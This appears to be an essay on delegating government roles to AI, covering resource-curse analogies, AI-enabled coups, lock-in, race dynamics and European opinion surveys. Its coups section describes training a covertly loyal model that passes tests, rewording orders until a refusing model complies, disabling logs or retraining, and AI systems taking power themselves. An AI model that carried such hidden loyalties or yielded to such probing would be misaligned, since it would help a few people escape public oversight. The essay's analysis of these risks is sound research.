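Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, considers the evidence robust that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, pooled earlier studies and also found a negative association between oil and democracy, though it varied considerably by region and institutions. Smith and Waldner, however, think in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the curse is overwhelmingly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that oil may have helped some new democracies to consolidate. Indonesia and the Latin American oil producers became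 democratic, and oil revenue arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

*The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) provides the most relevant result for established democracies. It compares each of 12 countries with a weighted mix of similar countries that had no oil shock. In most cases democracy suffered in the long run, but not where it had been strong before the shock. The sample is small, but Norway's experience is consistent with this result.

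So the oil evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in *The Intelligence Curse*. Money that rulers can collect without taxing their people seems to help some dictatorships last, but there is much less evidence that it turns working democracies into dictatorships. The finding about the 1970s also complicates the analogy, because AI profits now go mainly to companies, as oil profits once did. Governments would become rentiers only after taxing or owning AI on a large scale, which is also how many people hope to protect workers who lose their jobs. But if companies keep the profits, they could use the money to influence governments.

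Replacing a state's army and civil service with machines is the most worrying prospect AI raises, and no oil state has ever done it. The oil data therefore can neither rule out nor predict a stronger effect from AI.

### Coups that need fewer people

Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone wanting it, but an AI-enabled coup is a deliberate, illegitimate seizure of power by a person or small group who use AI systems in place of human supporters. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described the danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Institute, also discusses it in the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), which begins with how people stage coups without AI.

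The paper considers three ways AI could help one person or a small group take control of the state. First, a head of government could install systems that obey her personally instead of the law, and do so openly, as a modernisation programme. Second, someone at an AI company could train a model to serve him but behave normally in every test, so that ministries install it without knowing it is disloyal. Third, a small group could have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking. This third danger exists even if the state delegates nothing to AI.

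A coup's chance of success depends partly on how many people could refuse to take part. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a coup needs 30 officials, that a single refusal stops it, and that each official independently refuses with probability 10 per cent. The probability that all 30 comply is 0.9^30, or about 4 per cent. If obedient AI systems take over 25 of the posts, only five people could refuse, and the probability that none of them does is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent.

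But officials don't decide independently. They hear the same speeches, read the same legal advice and watch one another. The table gives the result under two other assumptions, with each official still refusing 10 per cent of the time on average.

| Assumption | Success with 30 officials | Success with 5 officials and 25 obedient AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals are independent, and one is enough to stop the coup | 4% | 59% |
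| Half the time the order looks lawful and nobody refuses; otherwise each official refuses with probability 20% | 50% | 66% |
| Refusals are independent, but the plotters can manage without any five of the 30 posts | 93% | 100% |

Having 30 officials protects the state much less than the first row suggests if one plausible legal opinion can persuade them all at once, or if the plotters don't need all of them. In either case, replacing them with AI does less damage. The jump from 4 to 59 per cent is therefore close to a worst case for the effect of AI, although replacing people helps the plotters in every row.

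The calculation leaves out some effects that would increase the danger. A colonel who thinks the coup will succeed anyway has a good reason to join it, so the five remaining officials might refuse less often once the plotters can count on the other 25 posts. If each refused with probability 5 per cent, the chance of success in the first row would rise from 59 to 77 per cent. Better odds would also tempt more people to try. Most would-be plotters never start because they can't trust enough accomplices, and the calculation leaves them out because it covers only coups already under way.

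### AI that refuses, and AI that keeps watch

The calculation also depends on the AI systems obeying. Developers could train them to refuse unlawful orders, and a system that reliably did so might protect a state better than an official who is afraid of losing their job. But there was about a 93 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^25) that at least one of the 25 officials whom AI replaced would have refused. If copies of a single model fill all 25 posts, they will tend to obey or refuse together, so the model has to refuse about 93 per cent of the time to offer the same protection.

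Plotters can also practise on a model. A general who sounds out a colleague risks being reported, but with a private copy of the software he can reword his order repeatedly. If the model refused 93 per cent of such requests and each rewording gave it a fresh chance to comply, there would be about an even chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeded. Logs he cannot delete, or a rule that sends refused orders to an outside body, would make this riskier for him, but someone who controls the whole system could switch both off or retrain the model. A more basic worry at present is that experiments have found machines more willing than people to follow dishonest instructions.

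Even a model that nobody could tamper with would have to identify unlawful orders. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models with judges because both have to apply old rules to cases the rule-makers didn't foresee. He asks whether anyone can specify in advance, in ordinary language, how a decision-maker should act in a truly new situation. Coups often present this problem. An order may cite an emergency decree, or two people may claim to be president after a disputed election. A model meant to obey the lawful government would first have to determine which claimant leads it.

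Whoever trains a model to refuse unlawful orders also partly decides which orders it refuses. A company whose systems run the police could, in effect, veto an elected government's lawful orders. For example, if voters elected a party that wanted to nationalise the company, its model might classify the nationalisation order as unlawful and refuse to help enforce it. This doesn't make refusal training a mistake, but for it to protect people from their government without giving power to a firm, the legislature would need to set the rules in public and the state would need more than one supplier.

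A commenter on the post *AI-enabled coups* points out that people who seize power through AI must trust it to act for them, and can't easily use other people to keep it under control at the same time. They would therefore make it easier for the AI systems to take power for themselves. This risk might deter plotters, though not all of them are prudent enough to heed it.

AI could also strengthen the people who oversee the government. A parliamentary committee with its own system could read every contract award and every order to the police, which no human staff could manage. Automation may also help because an instruction to a computer can leave a record that a private conversation doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues include AI delegates that argue for people's interests among their possible remedies, although they warn that humans may need still more AI to review what government systems do. If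 the committee's system is a copy of the government's, it may have the same hidden loyalty.

Sharing access to AI systems among parliament, courts and opposition parties would help most against exclusive capabilities, since a small group gains little from a system that its opponents also have. It would help less against automated enforcement, because an auditor who uncovers a plot still needs police to act on her report, and the discovery comes too late if the plotters control the police.

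### Power that nobody can take back

Dictatorships have usually ended because the ruler aged, the heirs quarreled, or the officials stopped believing in the cause. An AI official has none of these human weaknesses, since an operator can copy it exactly and check the copy against the original.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman take this idea much further in *AGI and lock-in*. They consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task that people can. With AGI, they argue, it would be technically feasible to preserve a detailed statement of almost any set of values without loss, and to build institutions that would competently pursue those values for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. For a dictator, this would mean officials who kept carrying out his wishes long after his death.

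This is a claim about what is feasible. Somebody would still have to build such an institution, choose its values and defend it from rival states, which would have AI too. Preserving a text also doesn't settle what it means in circumstances its writers never imagined, although a preserved AI interpreter might settle such questions consistently. The Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"* holds that transformative AI could produce societies that stay stable for billions of years, but it names lock-in as a weak point of the blog's own case. It calls the blog's treatment of lock-in hand-wavy and notes that no in-depth technical report supported it, only some informal notes by Riedel. The 40-page document behind *AGI and lock-in* partly fills that gap, but nobody can test a prediction about millions of years.

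Even without AGI or a dictator, a ministry can become unable to take work back from AI because its staff forget how to do it. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could begin before the software arrives. Once people expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to learn it and employers have less reason to teach it. The resulting loss of skills makes AI more necessary. Suppose a ministry stops training officials to score bids and a tenth of the experienced ones leave each year. After ten years, about 35 per cent remain (0.9^10), and most of those haven't scored a bid for a decade.

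The loss makes it harder for the ministry to oversee the system as well as to do without it. An official who has never scored a bid will find it hard to tell a good ranking from a bad one, so she can't pass Weizenbaum's test. She may still have an override button, but nobody at the ministry may know when to use it. The ministry would then have a legal right to take the task back but no practical ability to do so.

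But people can relearn how to score bids. The ministry could hire from the construction industry or borrow staff from another country, and might recover after a year or two of slow tenders. It could avoid most of the problem by having officials score one tender in ten by hand before they see the machine's ranking. This would keep them in practice and show where they disagree with the system. Scoring by hand costs money, so some future minister will want to cut it, but this loss of skill is still much easier to prevent than defeat by an automated army.

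How hard it is to take a role back from an AI system therefore depends mainly on who would have to do it. If a procurement system goes wrong, parliament, the courts and the police still exist outside it. But if the system runs the police, the people who want to switch it off may need the police to do so.

### Whether the danger comes with delegation

Political delegation would only partly cause the problem attributed to it in Claim A. If AI replaces most workers, governments will depend less on taxing their citizens' wages even if every minister and judge is human, so banning AI ministers would not restore that dependence. Somebody who accepts all of *The Intelligence Curse* should therefore worry first about ownership, taxation and the strength of democratic institutions.

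Delegation leaves fewer people who can refuse, object or take over when something goes wrong. The danger varies greatly with the role delegated. Plotters gain little from controlling the software that ranks hospital bids but a great deal from controlling the army, the police, the election authority or the court that decides who won an election. A state also gives up much less control if it buys from several suppliers and keeps people in the posts where a refusal would stop an unlawful order than if it runs everything on one company's model.

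However, safeguards can weaken over time. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more burdensome a restriction is, the stronger the incentive to get around it. They expect limits on AI's role to be mostly temporary, especially if other countries don't adopt them. A government can start with sensible limits and gradually exceed them without changing any law, as the ministry did in the hospital tender.

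Delegation therefore tends to follow this trajectory, but people can resist it if they maintain the means to do so. When AI scores bids or summarises files, they can resist late, because the rest of the state can still remove a bad system. The causal claim is strongest when AI has binding authority over armed force or over disputes about who holds office. In those cases, stopping halfway may be harder than never starting, because the state has handed over the institutions that would have to stop the process.

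## The argument that someone will do it anyway

A government might accept that no AI system should command its army, but its generals might argue that refusing is pointless because a rival state will do it anyway. The generals are making Claim B. Whether their prediction is true depends on how technology spreads and what other governments would gain, but using that prediction as an excuse is a moral argument.

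### Whether the technology is bound to arrive

People who find the prediction obvious often hold some form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt to the results. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, defends the weaker idea that in the long run it matters little which research people fund first. He allows that in a rerun of history the Industrial Revolution might have come at another time, or not at all.

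Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is that, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. A technology is possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints. He reasons that general progress makes even neglected technologies easier to develop. For example, if no government will pay for software that can run a ministry, firms will still build software to run hospitals and supply chains, and a small team could one day adapt it to run a ministry in a few weeks.

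Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be so difficult that no amount of effort would achieve it, or people might never develop a technology that they could, even if research continues. If research stops, the conjecture does not apply. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* omits the words "important" and "basic" and covers every capability that physics allows. This version is much harder to believe, because it includes things nobody has any reason to build, such as the machine for spreading caviar on roads that Grace (2022) mentions in *Let's think about slowing down AI*.

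Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, also doubts that economic forces are as strong as people assume. Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, and bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone, but nobody seriously tried to turn the discovery into a drug until 1939. Penicillin did arrive, so the example is consistent with Bostrom's conjecture, but it counts against the belief that a valuable technology must arrive soon.

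Bostrom qualifies his conjecture by saying that people who obtain a capability may use it in many ways, or never use it. For political roles, this qualification matters more than the conjecture itself. Even if the conjecture is true and software will one day be able to decide court cases, it doesn't follow that any country will appoint an AI judge.

### Whether the prediction excuses anyone

Suppose the official at the health ministry is sure that her successor would switch on automatic awards. She might reason like this:

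1. If I refuse to switch it on, my successor will do it.
2. So the outcome will be the same whatever I do.
3. An act that makes no difference to the outcome isn't wrong.
4. So it isn't wrong for me to switch it on.

The classic discussion of this reasoning is Glover's *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). Glover admits that the argument is very hard to contest for anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences. *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's course notes on the paper, describes him as someone who judges acts this way. He doesn't think taking a job in a chemical weapons laboratory is wrong if it really makes no difference. So he accepts step 3, but he thinks people are too quick to believe step 2.

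Glover describes the mistake of treating a tiny contribution as if it were nothing. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village where each of a hundred people has a lunch of a hundred beans, and each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but they all go hungry. Under Glover's principle of divisibility, each bandit is responsible for a share of the total harm, here equal to one whole lunch. The same principle applies to a ministry where fifty officials gradually stop scoring bids by hand. No official destroys the ministry's skill alone, but each is responsible for about a fiftieth of the loss.

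Divisibility doesn't help in the case of the successor, because the ministry switches on automatic awards only once, whichever official does it. So the consequentialist has to look for side effects. Glover discusses spirals, in which a small act encourages others, as when a party loses votes because it has been losing votes. An official who refuses may make it easier for her colleagues to refuse. Glover thought that acts of moral independence weaken social pressure and reduce undue reverence for the powerful. The official could also be wrong about her successor. If she is 90 per cent sure that he would comply, her refusal still has a 10 per cent chance of preventing the change.

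Other replies reject step 3. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a captain who invites a man called Jim to shoot one villager and says he will otherwise shoot that villager and nineteen others himself. Williams thought it matters morally that Jim would be the killer, even if the villager dies either way. Another reply appeals to fairness. Glover distinguished someone who stops helping to push a car, which makes the others push harder, from someone who doesn't vote, which burdens nobody. But according to the course notes, people who care about fairness think it is wrong not to do your part even when nobody else has to work harder.

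Glover's position is also awkward for public officials. According to the notes, he considers that people who believed in the excuse might use it to rationalise terrible behaviour, and that it might therefore be better kept secret. A private person might be able to act on a secret principle, but an official owes the public her reasons. If her only justification for automatic awards is a principle she should keep secret, she hasn't justified them to the people they affect.

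The excuse is even weaker for a group. Suppose ten officials could each switch on the system, and each would do so because they expect one of the other nine to. Their predictions are correct only because they all accept the excuse. If all ten rejected it, the system would stay off. A cabinet therefore can't defend itself by saying that some future minister would have switched the system on, when it could change the law or choose a different minister.

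### Two kinds of race

However, a cabinet doesn't control foreign governments, and in their case the argument is usually about competition. Grace describes a simple game in which two countries each decide whether to build a weapon. A country that builds loses 1 unit, and a country that builds alone also takes 10 units from the other. In each cell of the table, the first number is country A's payoff and the second is country B's.

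| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| **A builds** | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

A does better by building whether B holds back (9 instead of 0) or builds (−1 instead of −10). The same is true for B, so both build and end up with −1, although both would have got 0 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose that building is dangerous for everyone. If either country builds, there is a 50 per cent chance of a disaster that costs each of them 10 units. Otherwise they return to the first game. The average payoffs are then:

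| Stag hunt | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **A builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

A still prefers to build if B builds, but now prefers to hold back if B holds back. This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any one hunter can leave to catch a hare. Each will stay if he trusts the others to stay.

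Assurance, or good evidence that the other side will hold back, is enough to solve only the second game. With that game's payoffs, A should hold back if it is more than 80 per cent sure that B will. In the prisoner's dilemma, if A has the same evidence, it can expect to win 9 by building, so the countries have to change the payoffs, for instance with a penalty of more than 9 for building, or by making future cooperation depend on present restraint.

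The chance of disaster determines which game the countries are in. With Grace's numbers, building alone is worthwhile only if that chance is below 45 per cent, in which case the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Between 45 and 90 per cent they face a stag hunt, and above 90 per cent neither should build, whatever the other does. Grace made up the numbers to show that a dangerous technology need not produce an arms race. In a later article, *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, Grace (2023) adds that an ordinary arms race has a winner among the parties, whereas with AI the winner may be the AI itself.

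Governments can also disagree about the danger. If government A puts the chance of disaster at 60 per cent and government B puts it at 10, A would hold back if it trusted B to do the same, but B will build regardless. Assuring B that it will hold back would then make matters worse for A, so A would do better to persuade B that the danger is real.

### What makes a race more dangerous

In these tables, countries either build or hold back. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams that all build but choose how careful to be. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

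A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All choose the same safety level *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. No team gains by changing its choice when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

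With μ and enmity (*e*) both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent. Halving the enmity cuts the risk to zero for two teams and 60 per cent for five. The next table uses the paper's formulas with enmity at 0.5, and also covers teams that know something about capabilities.

| Risk of disaster | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 5 | 5 teams, μ = 5 |
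|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams know no capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Each knows only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Each knows everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

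Lower enmity always reduces the danger or leaves it at zero. Teams are safest when they know neither their own strength nor their rivals', but if they already know their own, learning about their rivals can reduce the danger (from 56 to 42 per cent) or increase it (from 3 to 10 per cent). Intelligence agencies that publish estimates of a rival's progress may therefore do harm, although openness also helps to build the trust that lowers enmity. Armstrong and colleagues recommend joint projects, shared discoveries and agreements on common aims.

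Their model assumes that one team wins the contest outright and that no team can leave. Both assumptions are plausible for a race to build the first very powerful AI, which is what they had in mind, but much less plausible for a race to appoint an AI minister.

### When one optimist is enough

Somebody may do it anyway even if nobody is competing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Any member can alone take a step that affects all the others, and each judges independently whether it would do good. If the step is harmful, most members may see that, but it will still be taken if one member mistakenly thinks it would do good and acts.

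If each of *N* parties independently has a probability *p* of acting, the probability that none of them acts is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is 5 per cent, that probability is about 23 per cent with 5 parties and about 64 per cent with 20. It rises even if no party becomes more reckless, because the most optimistic of twenty people is likely to be more optimistic than the most optimistic of five.

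This assumes that the parties make independent mistakes. If twenty governments took advice from the same consultant, they would tend to act or refrain together, so the chance that any of them acted would be closer to 5 per cent than to 64. But if one did act, the others might act at the same time.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. The simplest way is to share evidence and arguments before anyone acts, although people often still disagree afterwards. A party can also correct its own judgment by asking what the step would be worth if everybody else had decided against it. Careful bidders at auctions make a similar correction, because the highest bidder has probably overestimated the prize. In one of the paper's examples, a party that would otherwise act on any estimate of the step's value above zero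 should wait for an estimate above 0.54 if there are two parties, and above 1 if there are four.

A party can also keep its opinion and let the group decide. It might obey existing law, call a majority vote, or imagine how such a vote would go and follow the result. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias towards action, though few people would accept it. National laws can leave the problem unsolved between countries, because the most optimistic country may permit what all the others forbid.

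Some remedies face the same problem, because, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, one party can block a good plan as easily as it can start a bad one. If a treaty takes effect only when all 20 countries ratify it, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, the treaty fails about 64 per cent of the time. An agreement that starts with whichever countries are willing avoids this, but leaves the others free to act.

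Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour their principle. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against them. They reply that people may remember the mavericks who turned out to be right, and that unilateral action may have been useful mainly because past societies were too deferential. Ellsberg's case also differs importantly from political delegation, because he gave the public information with which to judge its rulers, whereas someone who gives an AI system power over other people leaves them with less control.

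### Relinquishment and its critics

If somebody is likely to act in the end, the safest course might be to prevent the technology from existing. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, made this case for genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. He was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a computer company, and wrote the essay for *Wired*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

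1. These technologies can produce things that copy themselves, so one accident or attack could spread without limit.
2. Small groups will be able to use them, because they need knowledge more than rare materials or large factories.
3. Defensive shields would come too late or be about as dangerous as the threat.
4. So people should relinquish the most dangerous technologies, by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

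Joy was also troubled by a passage that he then learned was by Theodore Kaczynski, whose bombs had killed three people. It describes people letting machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until society depends on them so much that switching them off would amount to suicide. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous but saw some merit in the reasoning, which anticipates the argument about gradual disempowerment.

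He didn't think relinquishment would be easy. He cited America's unilateral decision to give up biological weapons as a precedent, but warned that verification gets harder as forbidden work looks more like legitimate work. Monitors of nuclear tests could measure radioactivity, but monitors of commercial technologies would have to look inside private companies, which would mean some loss of privacy and trade secrets.

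Kurzweil, the inventor whose conversation with Joy had prompted the essay, replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that the developments were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. The futurist Max More likewise called relinquishment unrealistic in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000). But if oversight can shape how people use a technology, its uses are not inevitable, and the uses are what matter for political roles.

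Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, objected that nobody can judge in advance which technologies to forgo. As excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he argues that people can't even agree in hindsight whether cars have been good for society. This is a serious objection to banning a whole field of research, but a less serious one to forgoing a reform that could be hard to undo, because a government that can't foresee the results has a reason to prefer the choice it can later change.

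Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, shared some of Joy's concern but thought that prophets of technology have tunnel vision, which makes a future driven by technology seem unavoidable. Their example in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* is the 1950s prediction that every house would have its own nuclear plant. Engineers built nuclear power stations, but households never got reactors. The reason was probably cost more than collective wisdom, but the example shows how far the use of a technology can differ from what its inventors expect.

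Joy's argument depends on things that copy themselves and that a small group can release. An AI minister has neither property. A country can also refuse to appoint one without limiting anybody's research, so it gives up far less than it would by relinquishing a technology.

### Slowing down, and letting the careful go first

Grace defends a more modest kind of restraint, slowing down AI, by which she means anything from less funding to a halt on particular kinds of work until people are strongly confident they are safe. She thinks her colleagues in AI safety dismissed the idea too quickly, partly because they imagined it required terrorism or a world government. People also coordinate in more ordinary ways. For example, the whole world avoids eating sand without needing a treaty, because almost nobody would benefit from eating it. If powerful AI is likely to kill the people who build it,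 accurate information might achieve much of what an agreement would.

Grace's critics doubt that the information would be enough. Steven Byrnes, whom she quotes, expects regulation to fail because voters, politicians and businesses like technologies that create jobs and cure diseases. He also fears that the attempt would turn AI researchers against people who work on safety. Grace answers that many researchers also worry about AI's risks, and that asking them to be careful isn't a betrayal. Her second point is more convincing than her first, because researchers can worry about a risk in general and still think their own project is safe.

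Another objection, which Grace takes from the blogger Scott Alexander, is that campaigns for caution mostly slow down careful companies, because those are the ones that listen, and reckless companies then overtake them. On this view, careful actors should go first. That follows only if being first gives the winner lasting control and the careful actor knows how to make the technology safe. The careful actor must also stay careful while it races, but in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams get ahead by cutting safety.

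Grace tested the idea in a spreadsheet. In one of her examples, a developer faces a rival that puts everything into speed. If the developer puts everything into safety, its chance of finishing first falls from 50 per cent to zero. Unsafe AI has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and the same chance of permanently locking in a mediocre future. Half of the developer's safety work also benefits the rival. The developer's best choice in the model is still to put everything into safety, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than a chance of winning unsafely. Grace warns that her models probably aren't very good, and the result could reverse if less of the safety work benefited the rival. But they show that it can be a mistake to race even against someone who won't stop.

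She also objects to treating any temporary delay as worthless. Suppose that giving a role to an AI system will be worth either 10 or −6, with equal probability, and that nobody can take the role back. Acting now is worth 2 on average. If waiting loses 2 but reveals which result to expect, the government can adopt the system only in the good case, and waiting is worth 3 (half of 10, minus 2). But if the government could undo a bad decision and limit the total loss to 1, acting now would be worth 4.5, and waiting would be a mistake.

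Delay is valuable when a decision is hard to reverse and people will learn something in the meantime. Otherwise it only postpones the benefits, and some researchers argue it can be dangerous. Grace lists objections to delay, including that fast progress now may make later progress smoother and that safety work may be most useful just before dangerous systems arrive.

### How pressure could spread between governments

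Most of these models fit political roles badly, because one country's AI minister doesn't govern other countries' citizens. If 20 countries each have a 5 per cent chance of appointing one, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will. But the chance for any particular country is still 5 per cent, unless the first appointment changes what the others do. A cautious country that expects another to go first can even have a reason to wait, since it can watch what happens without being harmed if the appointment fails.

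The curse applies better inside a country, when one ministry can adopt a system that all the others then have to use. Between countries, appointing an AI could pressure other governments through faster decisions, investment or war, though none of the models measures how strong that pressure is.

A government can get most of the speed of an AI minister by using AI to support a human minister's decisions. Suppose the hospital tender takes 120 days: 90 for officials to read and score bids, 20 for losing firms to complain, and 10 for the minister to decide. If an AI system reads and scores the bids in a day, the tender takes 31 days. Removing the minister cuts that to 21. A government that kept its minister would be only ten days slower than a rival that didn't, which is a weak reason to give up control of procurement.

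Competition for investment could put more pressure on a government. A company may build its factory where it can get a permit in a week, and pay its taxes there. It may also prefer an impartial program to a judge who has friends in the local industry. But investors also want a way to challenge bad decisions, and a country that removed human appeals might lose some investors. Governments could agree on minimum standards for appeals, although each would then be tempted to offer slightly weaker appeals than its neighbours.

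War is the most serious case, because a missile may leave a commander only minutes to respond. A human decision takes up much of that time, so a state that automates it could gain an advantage over its rival. If that advantage is large and the systems are reliable, the states face something like a prisoner's dilemma. If each also fears that automated commanders could start a war by mistake, they may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each would keep people in charge if it could trust the other to do the same.

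That trust would be hard to establish. A system that advises a general can be the same as one that gives the orders, running on the same computers, so an inspector who examined it might not be able to tell whether the general still decides. Joy's warning about verification applies here, since the legitimate and forbidden uses may differ only in what happens in the command room during those few minutes.

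## What people accept, in surveys and experiments

A government considering AI for a political role can face pressure from its own voters as well as from rival states. Voters may want the change, or may punish the government for trying it. Supporters can point to a widely quoted figure, which Lechterman also cites, that 51 per cent of Europeans would replace some members of parliament with an algorithm.

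### Where the 51 per cent comes from

For *European Tech Insights 2021*, IE University in Spain surveyed 2,769 adults in nine European countries, the United States and China. In January 2021, it asked them how they would feel about having fewer members in their national parliament and giving the vacant seats to an AI algorithm that would use each person's data to "maximise your interests". Among the Europeans, 16 per cent were strongly in favour and 35 per cent somewhat in favour.

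Support varied a lot by country. Majorities were in favour in Spain (66 per cent), Italy (59), Estonia (56), Poland (55) and France (52), but not in Sweden (47), Germany (46), the Netherlands (44) or the United Kingdom (31). Support was 75 per cent in China and 40 per cent in the United States. Over 60 per cent of Europeans aged 25 to 34 were in favour, while most people over 55 were against.

The 51 per cent matches the simple average of the nine national results, which gives Estonia as much weight as Germany. Weighting the countries by population brings it to just under 50. If the sample was split evenly, each country had about 250 respondents, so a national figure could easily be off by six points even with random sampling, and these respondents instead came from online panels whose members answer surveys for small rewards. The survey therefore shows that Europeans were about evenly divided,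 but it can't establish that there was a majority.

The survey asked about replacing some MPs, not a whole parliament. But IE University announced the result under a headline saying that one in two Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots. The Greek outlet Protothema also left "some" out of its headline, *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021), but included it in the article.

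The wording of the question is a bigger problem than the headlines. It combines two proposals, so people who only want fewer politicians have to accept the algorithm to say so. Italians, for example, had voted four months earlier to cut their parliament by more than a third. The question also includes the claim that the algorithm would maximise respondents' interests, which is what a sceptic would doubt most. It has no "don't know" option either. In the same survey, 41 per cent of Europeans chose "I don't know" when asked whether Europe should side with the United States or China.

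Other answers in the survey suggest that many supporters didn't trust AI very much. Only about 30 per cent of Europeans would rather have an AI than a human decide on their own welfare payments. In Spain, 66 per cent would give parliamentary seats to an algorithm, but only 41 per cent would let one decide their benefits. This is odd, because members of parliament write the welfare laws. Perhaps people were thinking about AI when they answered the question about benefits, but about politicians when they answered the one about parliament. Europeans in the survey also said that ending corruption would most improve their belief in democracy.

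### Different questions, different answers

IE University has run the survey every year since 2019, and two other editions include questions similar to the one about parliament. For *European Tech Insights 2019* (2019), the university asked 2,576 adults in eight European countries in January 2019 how they felt about letting an AI make important decisions about the running of their country. The reported European figure was 25 per cent in favour, although the eight national figures average 29 per cent.

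IE University's *European Tech Insights 2024* (2024) asked people to imagine an app that uses their political opinions to suggest candidates they might like, then asked whether they would trust it to vote for them. Only 21.2 per cent said yes. The sample was more than 3,000 people in ten European countries, according to Davies (2024) in Euronews. The table shows the six countries that took part in all three editions of the survey.

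| Country | 2019: AI makes important national decisions | 2021: AI takes some seats in parliament | 2024: an app votes for me |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 43% | 44% | 30% |
| Germany | 31% | 46% | 21% |
| United Kingdom | 31% | 31% | 7% |
| Italy | 28% | 59% | 16% |
| Spain | 26% | 66% | 11% |
| France | 25% | 52% | 13% |

These figures can't show a trend, because the questions and panels changed, but they show how much the answer depends on what people think they are judging. Spain ranks fifth of the six countries in 2019 and 2024, but first in 2021. The Netherlands shows the opposite pattern. Small samples can't explain Spain's 40-point jump. The pandemic came between the first two surveys and may have changed some minds, but a likelier reason for the jump is that the 2021 question offered fewer politicians, which the other two did not.

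The 2024 result is bad news for the personal delegates that Hidalgo and Lavi propose, because a digital twin that votes on every bill needs at least as much trust as an app that votes once every few years. Younger people were more willing to let the app vote (34.8 per cent of those aged 18 to 24, against 8.8 per cent of those over 65). A single survey can't show whether they will keep that view as they grow older or lose it once they have more at stake in elections.

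In 2024, IE University also asked whether people were comfortable with AI making six kinds of administrative decision. Respondents could accept full automation, accept AI with some human supervision, or oppose the use of AI.

| Decision | Fully automatic | With human supervision | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching job seekers to jobs | 24.5% | 54.4% | 21.1% |
| Optimising city traffic | 22.8% | 54.6% | 22.6% |
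| Processing tax returns | 16.2% | 48.7% | 35.1% |
| Setting welfare payments | 12.4% | 46.2% | 41.4% |
| Granting immigration visas | 9.8% | 39.6% | 50.6% |
| Deciding who gets parole | 7.9% | 28.1% | 64.0% |

At most a quarter of people would give an AI system sole authority over any of these decisions. Resistance grows with how seriously a mistake would affect the person concerned, and is highest for parole, the decision most like a judge's. This fits the moral argument that AI judges are harder to justify than AI administrators, though the survey doesn't show whether people had that argument in mind or simply expected the software to make mistakes.

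Most supporters chose supervision, but the question didn't define the supervisor's role. The supervisor could be an official who reads the file and often disagrees with the system, or one who signs everything unread, as in the second year of the hospital tender.

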